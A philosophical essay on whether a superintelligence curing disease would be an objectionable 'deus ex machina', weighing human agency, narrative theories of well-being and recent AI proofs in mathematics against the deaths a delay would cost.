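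Who built the AI probably matters least in deciding whether it is an outside rescuer. Humans would have built it whether it used a century of medical research or ignored it, and whether it consulted doctors or worked alone. Who built it could also become less clear over time, if AIs designed by earlier AIs did the work.

Whether past efforts, like those of the chemist who died in 1950, were wasted depends on whether they are used. Choice matters more to the living, who might want their own decisions to affect what happens next. If a machine read every medical paper and then cured every disease in a week, that would be good for the dead chemist, because his work would be used, but bad for his granddaughter, also a chemist, because her decisions would make little difference.

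### Four results in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had set the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers covered 372 of them. OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single AI agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing time, which *On mass-produced math* very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

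People therefore did little except choose the problems. That choice still matters, because mathematicians had spent decades or centuries deciding which problems were worth solving. Wilton says of open problems that "the value they have is the value we have given them". The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, answers by imagining the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities. The answer is fair, because anyone who publishes an open problem is more or less asking for a solution, though the people who published these presumably did not expect hundreds of solutions on the same day.

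Some of the solutions used recent human work. Roman Sauer says that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, which he did in a paper with Sabine Braun. He found both the trick and the paper in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he says "could not be farther apart".

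An OpenAI system proved that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians checked the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

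This complaint about missing credit is a criticism of OpenAI's manners, but it is also evidence against treating the proof as an outside rescue, because it implies that the proof used earlier work. Missing credit also does harm because a physicist who never learns that the proof relied on her work can't take any satisfaction in that. The committee contributed to the outcome too. It found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, and it wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

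In December, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture with a mathematician on the team. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger systems called quadratic fields. Mathematicians measure the failure with objects called class groups. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that for every odd prime, a certain part of these groups would have an average size of exactly 2 in the imaginary quadratic fields. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for the prime 3 in 1971. Nobody proved it for 5 in the next 55 years, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

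DeepMind's agents generated the arguments for 5, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*. Carlo Pagano, of Concordia University in Montreal, guided them and was the only human collaborator. Because he was involved, the proof looks less like an outside rescue than the October papers do, but how much less depends on what he decided. If he chose the approach, the proof depended on his judgement, but if he mainly chose the problem and checked the results, he did only a little more than someone who writes a single prompt.

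The Riemann hypothesis, which says that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected pattern, is a clearer case of shared work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved it. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right place to try them. Then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He also calls the argument a descendant of an earlier one by Stepanov, who gave a proof of a related result.

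A human chose the approach to the Riemann proof, and the proof drew on a great deal of human mathematics. By those two measures, humans contributed more to it than to most of what OpenAI released in October. Mathematicians mourned it anyway, which suggests that some of their grief had nothing to do with an outsider solving the problem.

### Whether it felt like theirs

Jake Boggan moved to Budapest to study graph theory and thought about a problem called Barnette's conjecture on and off for 24 years. The summer before he found it in OpenAI's list, he believed for a few days that he had solved it. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he says he had spent thousands of hours on the problem and really enjoyed it, and that the news made him sad "in a far-off way", as if an ex-girlfriend had died in a car crash.

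Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says that Alpöge's announcement sent shivers down his spine. He compares the proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has disappeared. Alpöge writes of losing "a principal guiding light". The mathematician Terence Tao used a similar image when OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine reported that he called such problems "lighthouses" that attract human effort.

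A human proof of Barnette's conjecture would also have ended the quest to prove it. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after seven years of work, everyone else lost the chance to prove it first. Boggan might have felt just as sad if a graduate student had proved Barnette's conjecture. This grief is real, but it supports the objection only if people feel it more strongly because a machine ended the quest.

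Some of the complaints do depend on the solver being a machine. Wilton objects that OpenAI refused to say who wrote its papers, and thinks this implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. Nicholas Williams says the release feels like the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems marked someone out as a mathematician, and finds that sad for people who like solving them. One brilliant proof by a human would not have ended that era.

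Others complain that nobody understands the Riemann proof. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and no human has read them all. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. The organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof within a day, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accepts that the proof builds on more than a century of human work, but denies that it advances understanding in the same way. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof ought to give humans insight.

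There was also a lot of delight. Alpöge says Claude left him "in awe", and he expects the proof to be "one dawn across science of something far greater". Sauer was "stunned" to see his trick in solutions he calls deeply creative, and concluded that mathematicians should broaden their view of their work. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes one mathematician as saying that a human with one of the October results would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour for mathematicians under forty.

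Others felt both at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, begins with "Wow" and explains that OpenAI's model had settled a question he spent a couple of years on as a student, in some of the work he is proudest of. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, lists problems about percolation, the study of how fluids spread through random networks, that he had worked hard on decades ago, "but of course failing". He jokes that he could boost his ego by writing about the role of an inequality named after him.

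Sauer's and Boggan's reactions fit the idea that people mind less when a solution uses their own work. Sauer saw his construction do something he had never imagined, while Boggan saw a problem he loved get solved with no sign that his thousands of hours had helped. But two people are very little evidence. Those who wrote in to blogs in October were also reacting within days, and nobody knows how typical they were.

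Some people take a broader view of which achievements count as theirs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) mentions that the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre preferred to talk about "the pleasure one finds in watching mathematics move forward" rather than the pleasure of discovery. Someone who feels as Serre does would lose almost nothing if a machine made the advances, provided they could follow the work.

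Because of that condition, mathematicians still had work to do after the Riemann proof. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola produced a readable 73-page account. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao had already argued that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

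If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would still want to understand why it is true, and nobody else can do that for them. A doctor might also want to know why a drug works, but a patient can recover without either of them knowing.

### The smaller gift

Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that the share of the work humans do measures their influence, even though these cases might suggest it. In another post from the same series as his complaint about the Minds of the Culture, he imagines a very powerful AI that predicts a person will make $999,750 if left alone. The AI wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves, and she earns the rest exactly as predicted.

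She seems to have earned 99.975% of the million herself. But if she had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have forecast that too and given her the whole million. A different AI gives her $1,000,000 without aiming at any particular total, and leaves her to earn what she can. The table adds a third person, who would earn $400,000.

| Own earnings | Gift from the AI that tops up | Total with topping up | Total with a flat gift |
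|---|---|---|---|
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The first AI tops up people's earnings to a million dollars, so anyone who would earn less ends up with exactly a million. Working harder shrinks the gift without raising the total. The second AI gives a flat sum, so every dollar a person earns adds to their total. Yudkowsky writes that the second AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less", since it gives the woman in the example 4,000 times as much money and leaves her more control over how much she ends up with.

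One might object that she could still stop working after receiving the $250, and would then have only that. Yudkowsky answers that the AI gave her so little because it had correctly predicted that she would work. If she were the kind of person who would stop, it would have given her more. He compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which someone has to choose between boxes after an excellent predictor has decided what to put in them.

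A harder case is an AI that gives her a million dollars because it wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift is the same as the flat gift, but her total is fixed again. Yudkowsky accepts the odd result that her control depends on how the AI reached its decision. One of his readers suggested it would be clearer to say that her control depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. The AI's reasons matter because they determine what it would have done.

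She could want things besides control. Even with topping up, she really earned $999,750, just as the swimmer watched by a lifeguard really saved her friend, but her earnings don't change the total. With the flat gift, they do, but she may also have less reason to work. Yudkowsky observes that some rich parents help their children so much that the children never become strong.

The same comparison works for disease. Suppose a superintelligence will make sure Alzheimer's is cured by 2040. It forecasts that researchers will find a cure in 2041, so it sends them one useful hint. The researchers do almost all the work, but the cure would have come in 2040 whatever they did. Now suppose a second machine cures half of all diseases at once and commits to leaving the rest to human researchers. It does far more than the first, but the date of every remaining cure depends on those researchers. Someone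 who minds losing influence has a reason to prefer the second machine, although someone with one of the remaining diseases does not.

Yudkowsky doesn't ask for that sacrifice. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care "whether I or the AI cured cancer", so long as someone did. He wants people to shape their own lives, but he treats ending a disease as a different kind of goal. Defenders of the objection can disagree with him, but they can't cite him for support, even though he has thought hard about what too much help does to people.

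### Rules without a referee

For the parts of life where people do want to steer, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. He points out that people pray to gods but not to gravity. Gravity doesn't adjust to anyone's needs, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes. People could plan around the improved rules in the same way, as long as those rules were stable and understandable.

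He compares this to courts that follow their own past decisions. He used to think the practice showed too much respect for the past, until he learned that it lets people predict how the law will be applied and make their own plans. One reader made a similar point about welfare payments, saying he would rather receive a fixed amount each week than have an official decide how much he deserved or try to improve him by giving him less.

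Another reader worried that rules good enough for humans might be too complicated for anyone to follow. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict judges fairly well because judges think in similar ways to them, even though a judge's mind is far more complicated than the laws of physics. He admitted that modern law fails his own test, since nobody can know all of it.

A machine that published every cure and shut itself down would come close to what he describes. From then on, medicine would work by better rules, and no machine would be deciding whether to help a particular patient. But people would have no cancer left to cure. Stable rules protect the choices people make after the rescue, but not their part in the rescue. To protect that, the machine would have to improve the rules of research instead, perhaps by publishing a complete account of how human cells work and leaving doctors to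 find the treatments, though patients would have to wait longer for them.

### Tasks kept for humans

The other way to keep people involved is to reserve some tasks for them. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people could still do in a world where machines can do everything better. One of his answers is artificial purpose, meaning goals that people take on at least partly to have something to strive for. A golfer's goal, for example, includes getting the ball into the hole by hitting it there herself, so she wouldn't achieve it by carrying the ball or having a robot play for her.

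Reserving tasks for people differs from Yudkowsky's proposal of stable rules, under which people's efforts matter because no machine will do the job for them. A machine could do a reserved task at any moment, but everyone has agreed not to ask it to. The usual complaint is that such tasks are make-believe, like the "cute little roles" that Yudkowsky dismissed.

Golf's obstacles are artificial, but the ball really goes in or doesn't, and the golfer isn't pretending about anything, so the complaint about golf is too hasty. Mathematics could survive in the same way for people who want to solve a problem by human thought alone, but it would be harder to protect. A golf robot doesn't spoil anyone's game unless they bring it along, while one person with a few hundred dollars' worth of computing can end the search for everyone who would rather not see the answer.

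The complaint is much stronger about disease. A researcher who reserves Alzheimer's for human scientists because she wants to cure it herself would have a goal as real as the golfer's, but the disease would continue only because she and others had agreed not to let AI cure it. Bostrom's artificial purposes work best when nobody outside the game needs it to end, and here patients would need a cure.

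## Do standards for plays apply to lives and history?

A playwright can keep someone ill for as long as the plot needs. In Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, the hero has spent ten years alone on an island with a snakebite that won't heal. At the end Heracles, now a god, appears above the stage and promises him a cure at Troy. Audiences don't blame Sophocles for the ten years, because no real person suffered through them. But it would be monstrous for a doctor to keep a patient in pain for ten years so that the cure would come at a better moment.

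One quick reply to the deus ex machina objection is that it applies literary standards to ethics, where they don't belong. Aristotle was advising poets on how to write tragedies, and his advice wasn't meant to guide sick people in choosing whose help to accept. The reply challenges the premise that human history is enough like a story for an outside rescue to spoil it. If that premise is false, the objection fails whether or not a superintelligence would be an outsider.

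### What a play has and history lacks

A play's author is responsible for how it ends. When Aristotle complains about Medea's chariot, he is criticizing Euripides, who could have got her out of Corinth some other way. Nobody plotted the history of medicine, so an abrupt ending to it would not mean that someone had plotted it badly.

A play also has an audience that comes partly for the suspense and may feel cheated if a god cuts it short. Amy Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?* (2023), stresses one of the differences between literature and life listed by the philosopher Johan Brännmark: literature should entertain, but that isn't the purpose of life. Schoolchildren may one day find the history of how disease ended disappointing, but that would be a poor reason to wish disease had lasted longer.

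A playwright also chooses where the story ends. Euripides stopped when Medea flew away, so her escape shapes how we see everything before it. History would continue after the week-long cure, and whether the cure looked like an ending would depend on where a historian stopped. Kauppinen doubts that even a single life has the beginning, middle and end that Aristotle wanted from a plot, since he doesn't think childhood is a complication or old age a resolution.

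In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story, and thinks a patient could reasonably give up a few more good weeks if an earlier death made a better ending. But someone who delayed a cure to give history a better ending would be giving up other people's time, not just their own.

The most important difference is that characters in a play don't really suffer. Gilmore (2015), reviewing Peter Lamarque's *The Opacity of Narrative*, quotes Lamarque's remark that the Veneerings, a couple in Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*, are "not just people but elements in an artistic design". Readers can explain what happens to such characters by its cause in the story or by its role in the plot. For real patients, only the first kind of explanation is available, such as the mosquito bite that gave a child malaria.

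It is still natural to call history a story, but the word covers very different things. Lamarque (2004) argues in *On not expecting too much from narrative* that a narrative requires very little, and that literary narratives are a misleading model for the rest. In another review of *The Opacity of Narrative*, James Harold thinks Lamarque is especially good on this ambiguity, and on why fictional narrative is a poor fit for the minimal kind that people might apply to their own lives. The objection seems to depend on the same ambiguity. History is a story in the minimal sense, because people can relate its events in order and say what led to what, but the rule against outside rescues comes from well-made plays, a much narrower class.

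Literature as a whole might not support the rule. Berg points out that *David Copperfield* ties its side plots back into the main one, while in *Ulysses* characters drift in and out and important points stay unresolved. Someone who wanted history to read like a great book would therefore have to choose between different standards.

A defender of the objection could reply that audiences may dislike a deus ex machina because they already believe, outside the theatre, that what people do should make a difference. In that case, drama took the standard from life. This is plausible, but the defender would still need to give reasons for accepting the standard that don't depend on anyone's taste in plays.

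### A beautiful life and a good one

Fred Feldman suspects that when people compare a politician who climbs slowly to success with one who starts at the top and falls, they may see "a sort of excellence, or beauty, or appropriateness" in the first career. He doesn't deny that the beauty is there but, as Kauppinen explains, thinks it would be aesthetic value, not a benefit to the politician. In *Pleasure and the Good Life*, Feldman argues that a carefully developed hedonism can withstand counterexamples based on the shape of a life.

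We can admire the shape of a life without thinking it was good for the person who lived it. Oedipus's life has a magnificent shape, but nobody would wish it on a friend. Someone who feels that the week-long cure would be a let-down could be judging history in the same way, as a critic judges a play. They might be right that the cure would make history a worse story, but that wouldn't show that anybody was worse off.

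Velleman says that by a better life story he means "the story of a better life", not one that is better to tell or to hear. In a note to *Well-Being and Time*, he adds that he is concerned with how well a life goes for the person living it, not with whether it is praiseworthy, pleasing or significant. He also thanks Michael Slote for warning him that readers might confuse his view with one sometimes attributed to Nietzsche, on which literary considerations determine what a life is worth.

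This tells us what Velleman means, but not whether his reactions to examples are free of aesthetic taste. In another note, he allows that a person could reasonably choose intense highs and lows over steady contentment, even when neither life contains more momentary well-being. That may be a judgement about what is good for people, but it could also reflect aesthetic taste, since a novelist would choose the same life to write about.

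Kauppinen gives a more convincing answer, because he considers a case in which a life's value as a story differs from its value for the person living it. A life that goes from one success to the next may make a boring story, he says, but the person is no worse off for that. Other things being equal, people are better off without failure and hardship. He thinks what matters is how the events of a life are actually related, such as whether someone's early work helped bring about a later success. Those relations exist whether or not anybody tells the story, and people can tell several true stories about one life without changing how good it was.

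The same test works for medicine. In one history, human researchers cure a disease or two every year, with no great setbacks and no heroes, until no diseases are left. In another, a plague nearly wipes everyone out before three exhausted doctors find a cure for everything. A film-maker would want the second history, but anyone who had to live through one of them would choose the first.

The dull human history has hardly any plot, so someone who thinks a machine's cure would be worse than that history can't just be asking for a better plot. They must be objecting that people's efforts lead to the cure in the human history but not when a machine finds it. That objection is intelligible, and Feldman's diagnosis doesn't explain it away.

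### Taking the theatre out

However, the narrativists' answer changes what the objection is about. If the good thing is that people's efforts lead to something worthwhile, one can say so without mentioning stories.

The philosopher Connie Rosati makes this point in the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010). She accepts that the value of a life depends on how its parts are related over time, but she doubts that narrative relations add any value of their own. When a pianist succeeds after years of study, the benefit to her is that she has succeeded at something worth doing, even if we can also say her success "means" that those years were not wasted. Theories of well-being can account for that benefit without mentioning narrative. John Rawls, for example, thought that a good life consists roughly in carrying out a rational plan.

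Velleman would say that something is left over, because he thinks later events change the meaning of earlier ones. Even if he is right, it is the success of the pianist's studies that changes their meaning, not any resemblance between her life and a play. The objection to AI can lose its theatre in the same way:

1. It is good for people when their efforts contribute to a worthwhile goal they have worked for.
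2. If a superintelligence ended disease without using human research, many people's efforts would have contributed nothing to ending it.
3. Those people would therefore miss a good that they would have had if their work had led to the cure.

This version is an argument about agency, people's power to bring things about by what they do. It doesn't depend on history being like a story, so it doesn't misapply literary standards.

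The objection is also narrower in this form. A rescue can no longer be faulted for being abrupt, implausible or an anticlimax, although these faults are much of what makes "deus ex machina" sound like a criticism. The loss is now limited to the particular people who made the efforts, so someone who never worked on any disease hasn't suffered it.

The argument would also apply to a human's discoveries. Suppose a reclusive genius who had never read a medical paper worked out every cure from physics. Her discoveries would leave other researchers' work as unused as a superintelligence's would. Most people would still call this a human triumph. A defender of the objection who agrees with them but rejects the machine's cure needs a further reason, such as that she was one of us.

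Rosati does think that telling stories about ourselves is useful. The right story can support a person's sense of her own worth and help her move forward, especially after a failure, and the same events usually allow several faithful versions. A researcher whose work a machine had overtaken could say that she spent thirty years on something that turned out not to matter or, if it were also true, that she spent them keeping patients alive until a cure arrived. One reader of Rosati's essay objected that people in bad circumstances should try to improve them instead of deluding themselves with a comforting story. That is often good advice, but this researcher would have nothing left to change.

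### Nietzsche's god of crucibles

Not every philosopher wants to separate what makes a life good from what makes it beautiful. Kauppinen names John Martin Fischer as an exception among narrativists, because Fischer seems content for narrative value to be a kind of aesthetic value. Fischer also connects narrative with acting freely, according to Berg, and thinks a life may be more like a book of short stories than a single long work.

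A defender of the objection could side with Fischer and keep the comparison with drama. The week-long cure would then be a blemish on history, much as the chariot may be a blemish on *Medea*. This position is coherent, but it makes the complaint much smaller. A woman who has just recovered from cancer could agree that the cure is a blemish and still prefer being well to being part of a better-composed history.

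To answer her, the defender would have to say that aesthetic value matters more than health. Friedrich Nietzsche comes close to this in *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), where he claims that existence and the world are eternally justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon. He also supplies something like the author and audience that history otherwise lacks. He suggests that human beings are images made by a creative power behind the world, and that they understand their own significance about as well as soldiers painted on a canvas understand their battle.

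In section 17, Nietzsche applies the phrase "deus ex machina" to science. He thinks early Greek tragedy gave its audience a metaphysical comfort, a sense that life is powerful and indestructible beneath the suffering. Later playwrights could no longer provide this, so they rewarded the battered hero with a splendid marriage or sent in a god. Nietzsche sees the same shallow cheerfulness in these endings and in people who believe that knowledge can correct the world. Their deus ex machina is "the god of machines and crucibles", the forces of nature put to work for human purposes.

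Nietzsche is attacking the hope that knowledge will put the world right, whoever produces it. His complaint sounds like the objection to AI, but he made it a century and a half ago about science done by humans. By his standard, a cure from a hospital laboratory would come from the god of crucibles as much as one from a superintelligence would. A defender of the objection who wishes that human doctors had ended malaria shares the optimism he was attacking. If the painted soldiers could feel their wounds, the beauty of the picture would hardly settle whether the painter had treated them well.

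### Lives that make poor stories

Another way to resist the objection is to deny that a good life needs to be a coherent whole. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson distinguishes two kinds of people. Diachronic people naturally think of the self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. Episodic people don't, although they know they are the same human being throughout. Strawson, who is Episodic, remembers falling out of a boat and the water rushing up at him, but has no sense that this happened to the self he is now aware of.

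Strawson writes that he has "absolutely no sense of [his] life as a narrative with form". He thinks people can flourish this way, and cites Montaigne, who complained of a grotesquely bad memory and thought he was better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson suspects that philosophers who say good lives require a narrative outlook are describing themselves.

*Spectator to One's Own Life* (2024) describes attempts by several of Strawson's opponents to accommodate his experience. It quotes the philosopher Marya Schechtman, one of his main targets, as calling his report "completely plausible". Lukić (2024), by contrast, argues that Strawson limits the narrative account of the self without offering a real alternative to it.

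More important for the objection to AI, Strawson is mainly attacking the idea that people should see their lives as stories, and Kauppinen doesn't say they should. He says that people who never think of their lives this way can still have lives with plenty of narrative value, because their efforts can still succeed or fail.

Strawson makes it doubtful that everyone would mind wasted effort, though he doesn't show that it is harmless. He says that he cares about how he is now, and that the past matters only because it has shaped him, as practice shapes a musician's playing even if she remembers none of the sessions. An Episodic researcher could feel this way about thirty years in a laboratory. If a machine found the cure, she would still have the skill and patience she had acquired there. Kauppinen would still say that her life would have gone better if the work had succeeded. But if she sincerely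 saw no loss, it is hard to know what he could point to to change her mind.

Like the narrativists, Berg is concerned with how the events of a life are actually connected, but she argues that prizing such connections makes lives narrower. In one example, Sasha has read about Albania for years, but his interest has faded, and when he wins a free trip he would rather go to Argentina. Someone who valued cohesion for its own sake would count the switch against him. Berg thinks it could be right to switch even if he still enjoyed Albania, because his time is limited and other places are interesting too.

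Her next example is Michael, a new science teacher deciding how to spend his free time. He could tutor teenagers or help at a soup kitchen, read about bioethics or try graphic novels, and join a chemistry group or a kickball team. In each pair, the first option fits better with his job. Choosing it once would do no harm, but if he chose it every time, his life would be almost entirely about teaching science. He would never meet the people at the soup kitchen, or find out what it is like to be bad at kickball, which might have helped him with pupils who struggle.

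Tasha, a consultant, joins a bowling league and turns out to be good enough to go professional. Going professional would complete the story of her hard work, but she would lose her teammates and the freedom to play without pressure. Berg sees no obvious answer to what Tasha should do, and writes that "sometimes it's okay for our sacrifices to stay unredeemed."

Berg also compares three whole lives:

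- Andy starts as a docker, rises to lead the national union, and sees Congress pass the workers' rights bill he fought for just before he retires.
- Becca is a competent tailor who turns down chances to expand her business, because she wants time for her marriage, drawing, dancing and magic tricks.
- Crystal wants to try everything once. She has been a social worker, a barista and a car salesperson, and not much stays the same except her cats and her banjo.

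Andy's life makes by far the best story, but Berg denies that it is clearly the best life. She thinks narrativists face a dilemma, which she adapts from John Christman's work on personal identity. If their standards are strict, they must tell Becca and Crystal to live more like Andy, which is implausible. If they relax the standards until all three lives meet them, their theory adds nothing, since nearly anyone can find some connection between one choice and the next.

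She concedes that a tightly organised life may be best for some people, such as Andy. He would have lost a great deal if a machine had drafted the bill and persuaded Congress to pass it without him. Crystal, by contrast, would probably be learning another job within a month if a machine took over her latest one. The loss from an outside rescue would therefore fall mainly on people who had organised their lives around one goal, as many medical researchers have.

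Berg's examples show that a life can go well with its main project unfinished. They don't show that Alzheimer's researchers would lose nothing if a machine cured the disease, because Sasha and Tasha can choose whether to carry on and the researchers couldn't. Still, someone who has spent twenty years on a disease may be relieved to have a good reason to do something else.

### From one life to humanity

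The discussion so far has been about single lives, but the objection is about history. It therefore also assumes that a history shared by billions of people can go well or badly in the way a life can, either for humanity itself or for the people in it. Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a cow has good and bad moments, but that its life as a whole has no value for it because it can't care about anything that lasts as long as a life. What is good for a creature has to be connected with that creature's point of view. Humanity has no point of view at all, which counts against the idea that a history could be bad for humanity itself. Individual people can care about human history, so if anyone loses by an outside rescue, it must be some of them.

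Elizabeth Harman's case of the two gay men, who live through opposite changes that neither of them caused, is the best reason to think that people can gain or lose in this way. Kauppinen guesses that the luckier man shares in his community's success. If that is right, and if people can identify with humanity as they do with smaller groups, then someone who did no medical research could have a slightly better life because humans rather than a machine had ended disease.

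But the case may not depend on what the community did. Suppose a foreign power conquered the country and imposed equal rights, and attitudes then changed for good without any gay person having campaigned for it. The man who lives to see acceptance still seems to have the better of the two lives. Perhaps he has a little less to be proud of than if his own community had won the change, and a defender of the objection can fairly point to that difference. But most of what made his life preferable is still there, because things got better for people he felt he belonged with. In the same way, the end of disease would be good news for anyone who cares about humanity, even if a machine brought it about.

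## Does ending suffering matter more than who ends it?

The welfare reply to the objection is that a loss of narrative value is not a good reason to leave anyone ill. People who give this reply can grant that a story loses some value when the rescue comes from outside. They can even think that a machine's cure would be slightly worse news than a human one, and still feel that the difference is too small to mention to a patient.

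The reply has a strict version and a looser one. The strict version gives narrative value no weight while anyone is suffering badly. The looser version always gives it some weight, though severe suffering usually outweighs it. Both support taking the week-long cure, but only the looser version allows that a good enough story could justify leaving someone ill for an extra day.

### Counting for nothing

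The strict form suits emergencies. People at a road accident don't care which bystander saves the victim, and a surgeon who stood back so that a student could save the patient would be in serious trouble if the patient died.

Someone is always suffering badly somewhere. If the shape of a life doesn't matter while that is true, nobody has ever had a reason to care about it. On this view, a student who ignores a published proof to find her own cares about something that doesn't matter. Mountaineers lose toes to frostbite and go back, which suggests that people will put up with a good deal of pain for an achievement. Such students and mountaineers may all be mistaken, but it would take a strong argument to show it.

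Some philosophers have given one kind of good absolute priority over another. W. D. Ross thought it likely that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. Richard Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, quotes this and finds it implausible, because he thinks an enormous amount of pleasure would equal a very small amount of virtue. A similar doubt applies to giving the ending of suffering absolute priority over who ends it. If a machine could make a million people's life's work worthwhile by publishing a cure a day later, and the only harm was one more day of one person's migraine, it would be odd to insist that the million people's work counts for nothing.

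The looser form is easier to believe, but anyone who holds it has to say how much suffering is at stake and how much the story is worth.

### Ten years of waiting

Suppose a superintelligence could end disease now, and human researchers could do it in ten years. An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). At that rate, 49 million young children would die over those ten years.

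The real number would probably be lower, because child deaths are falling. The United Nations report *Levels and trends in child mortality* (UN IGME, 2026) projects 27.3 million deaths between 2025 and 2030, which implies a fall of about 2% a year. If that continued, about 44 million children would die over the ten years.

| Length of delay | Deaths of children under five |
|---|---|
| One hour | 560 |
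| One day | 13,400 |
| One week | 94,000 |
| One year | 4.9 million |
| Ten years | 44 million |

The first four rows use the 2024 rate. Curing disease would not prevent all of these deaths, since some children die in accidents and about a fifth of newborn deaths come from complications during childbirth. But the table leaves out everyone over five, including nearly everyone who dies of cancer or heart disease.

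According to WHO, proven and cheap measures could already prevent most of these deaths. A machine that only published new cures would do little for a child who dies because she never received an existing vaccine. The imagined cures would save her, but mainly because they reach every village, so the example is partly about delivery rather than discovery. This is also uncomfortable for defenders of the objection who think humans should be the ones to end disease, because humans have had the means to end a large part of it for years. Deaths of young children have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed sharply since 2015.

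To justify a ten-year wait, the better story would have to be worth at least what those 44 million children would lose. If each of them would otherwise have lived another sixty years, they would lose about 2.6 billion years of life in total, which is almost four months for each of the 8.3 billion people now alive. The history in which humans cured disease would therefore have to be worth almost four extra months of life to the average person.

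Some people might think a human cure is worth waiting for, but far fewer people would gain from the wait if the loss from AI ending disease falls mainly on those who worked to end it. If there are ten million of them, the human cure would have to be worth about 260 years of life to each to justify the wait, several times as long as any of them will live.

A defender could reply that the benefit would last much longer than the wait, because people born centuries from now would also belong to a species that had cured its own diseases. If a hundred billion of them shared that benefit, it would have to be worth only about ten days to each to justify the wait.

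The eradication of smallpox, a terrible disease, is a rough test of how much people care who ends suffering. Humans achieved it in 1980, and people who learn about it are often proud of it. But probably few would give up ten days of their own lives to ensure that humans, and not a machine, had done it. Most people born since then rarely think about smallpox.

### Two radiologists or one

Breast cancer screening has already raised, on a small scale, the choice between a better result and more human involvement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and also helped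 them spot tumours.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. It improved detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are the least likely to do harm.

Women in the AI group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per thousand women, compared with 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues didn't measure deaths, so their figures don't show how many lives the AI would save.

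A hospital that kept two radiologists on every scan because it valued the doctors' part in the work would find that policy hard to defend to one of the 67 women. This case is easy because a radiologist still reads every scan, so humans give up very little of their role. But if AI takes over medicine gradually, most of the steps may look like this one. Anyone who wants to keep the leading role for humans would have to refuse some particular step, and some patients would do worse because of it.

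### The people who wait

Adding up losses and gains hides the fact that they would go to different people. Velleman's patient gives up a few good weeks so that his own life will end better, but people who died during the ten-year wait would get nothing in return.

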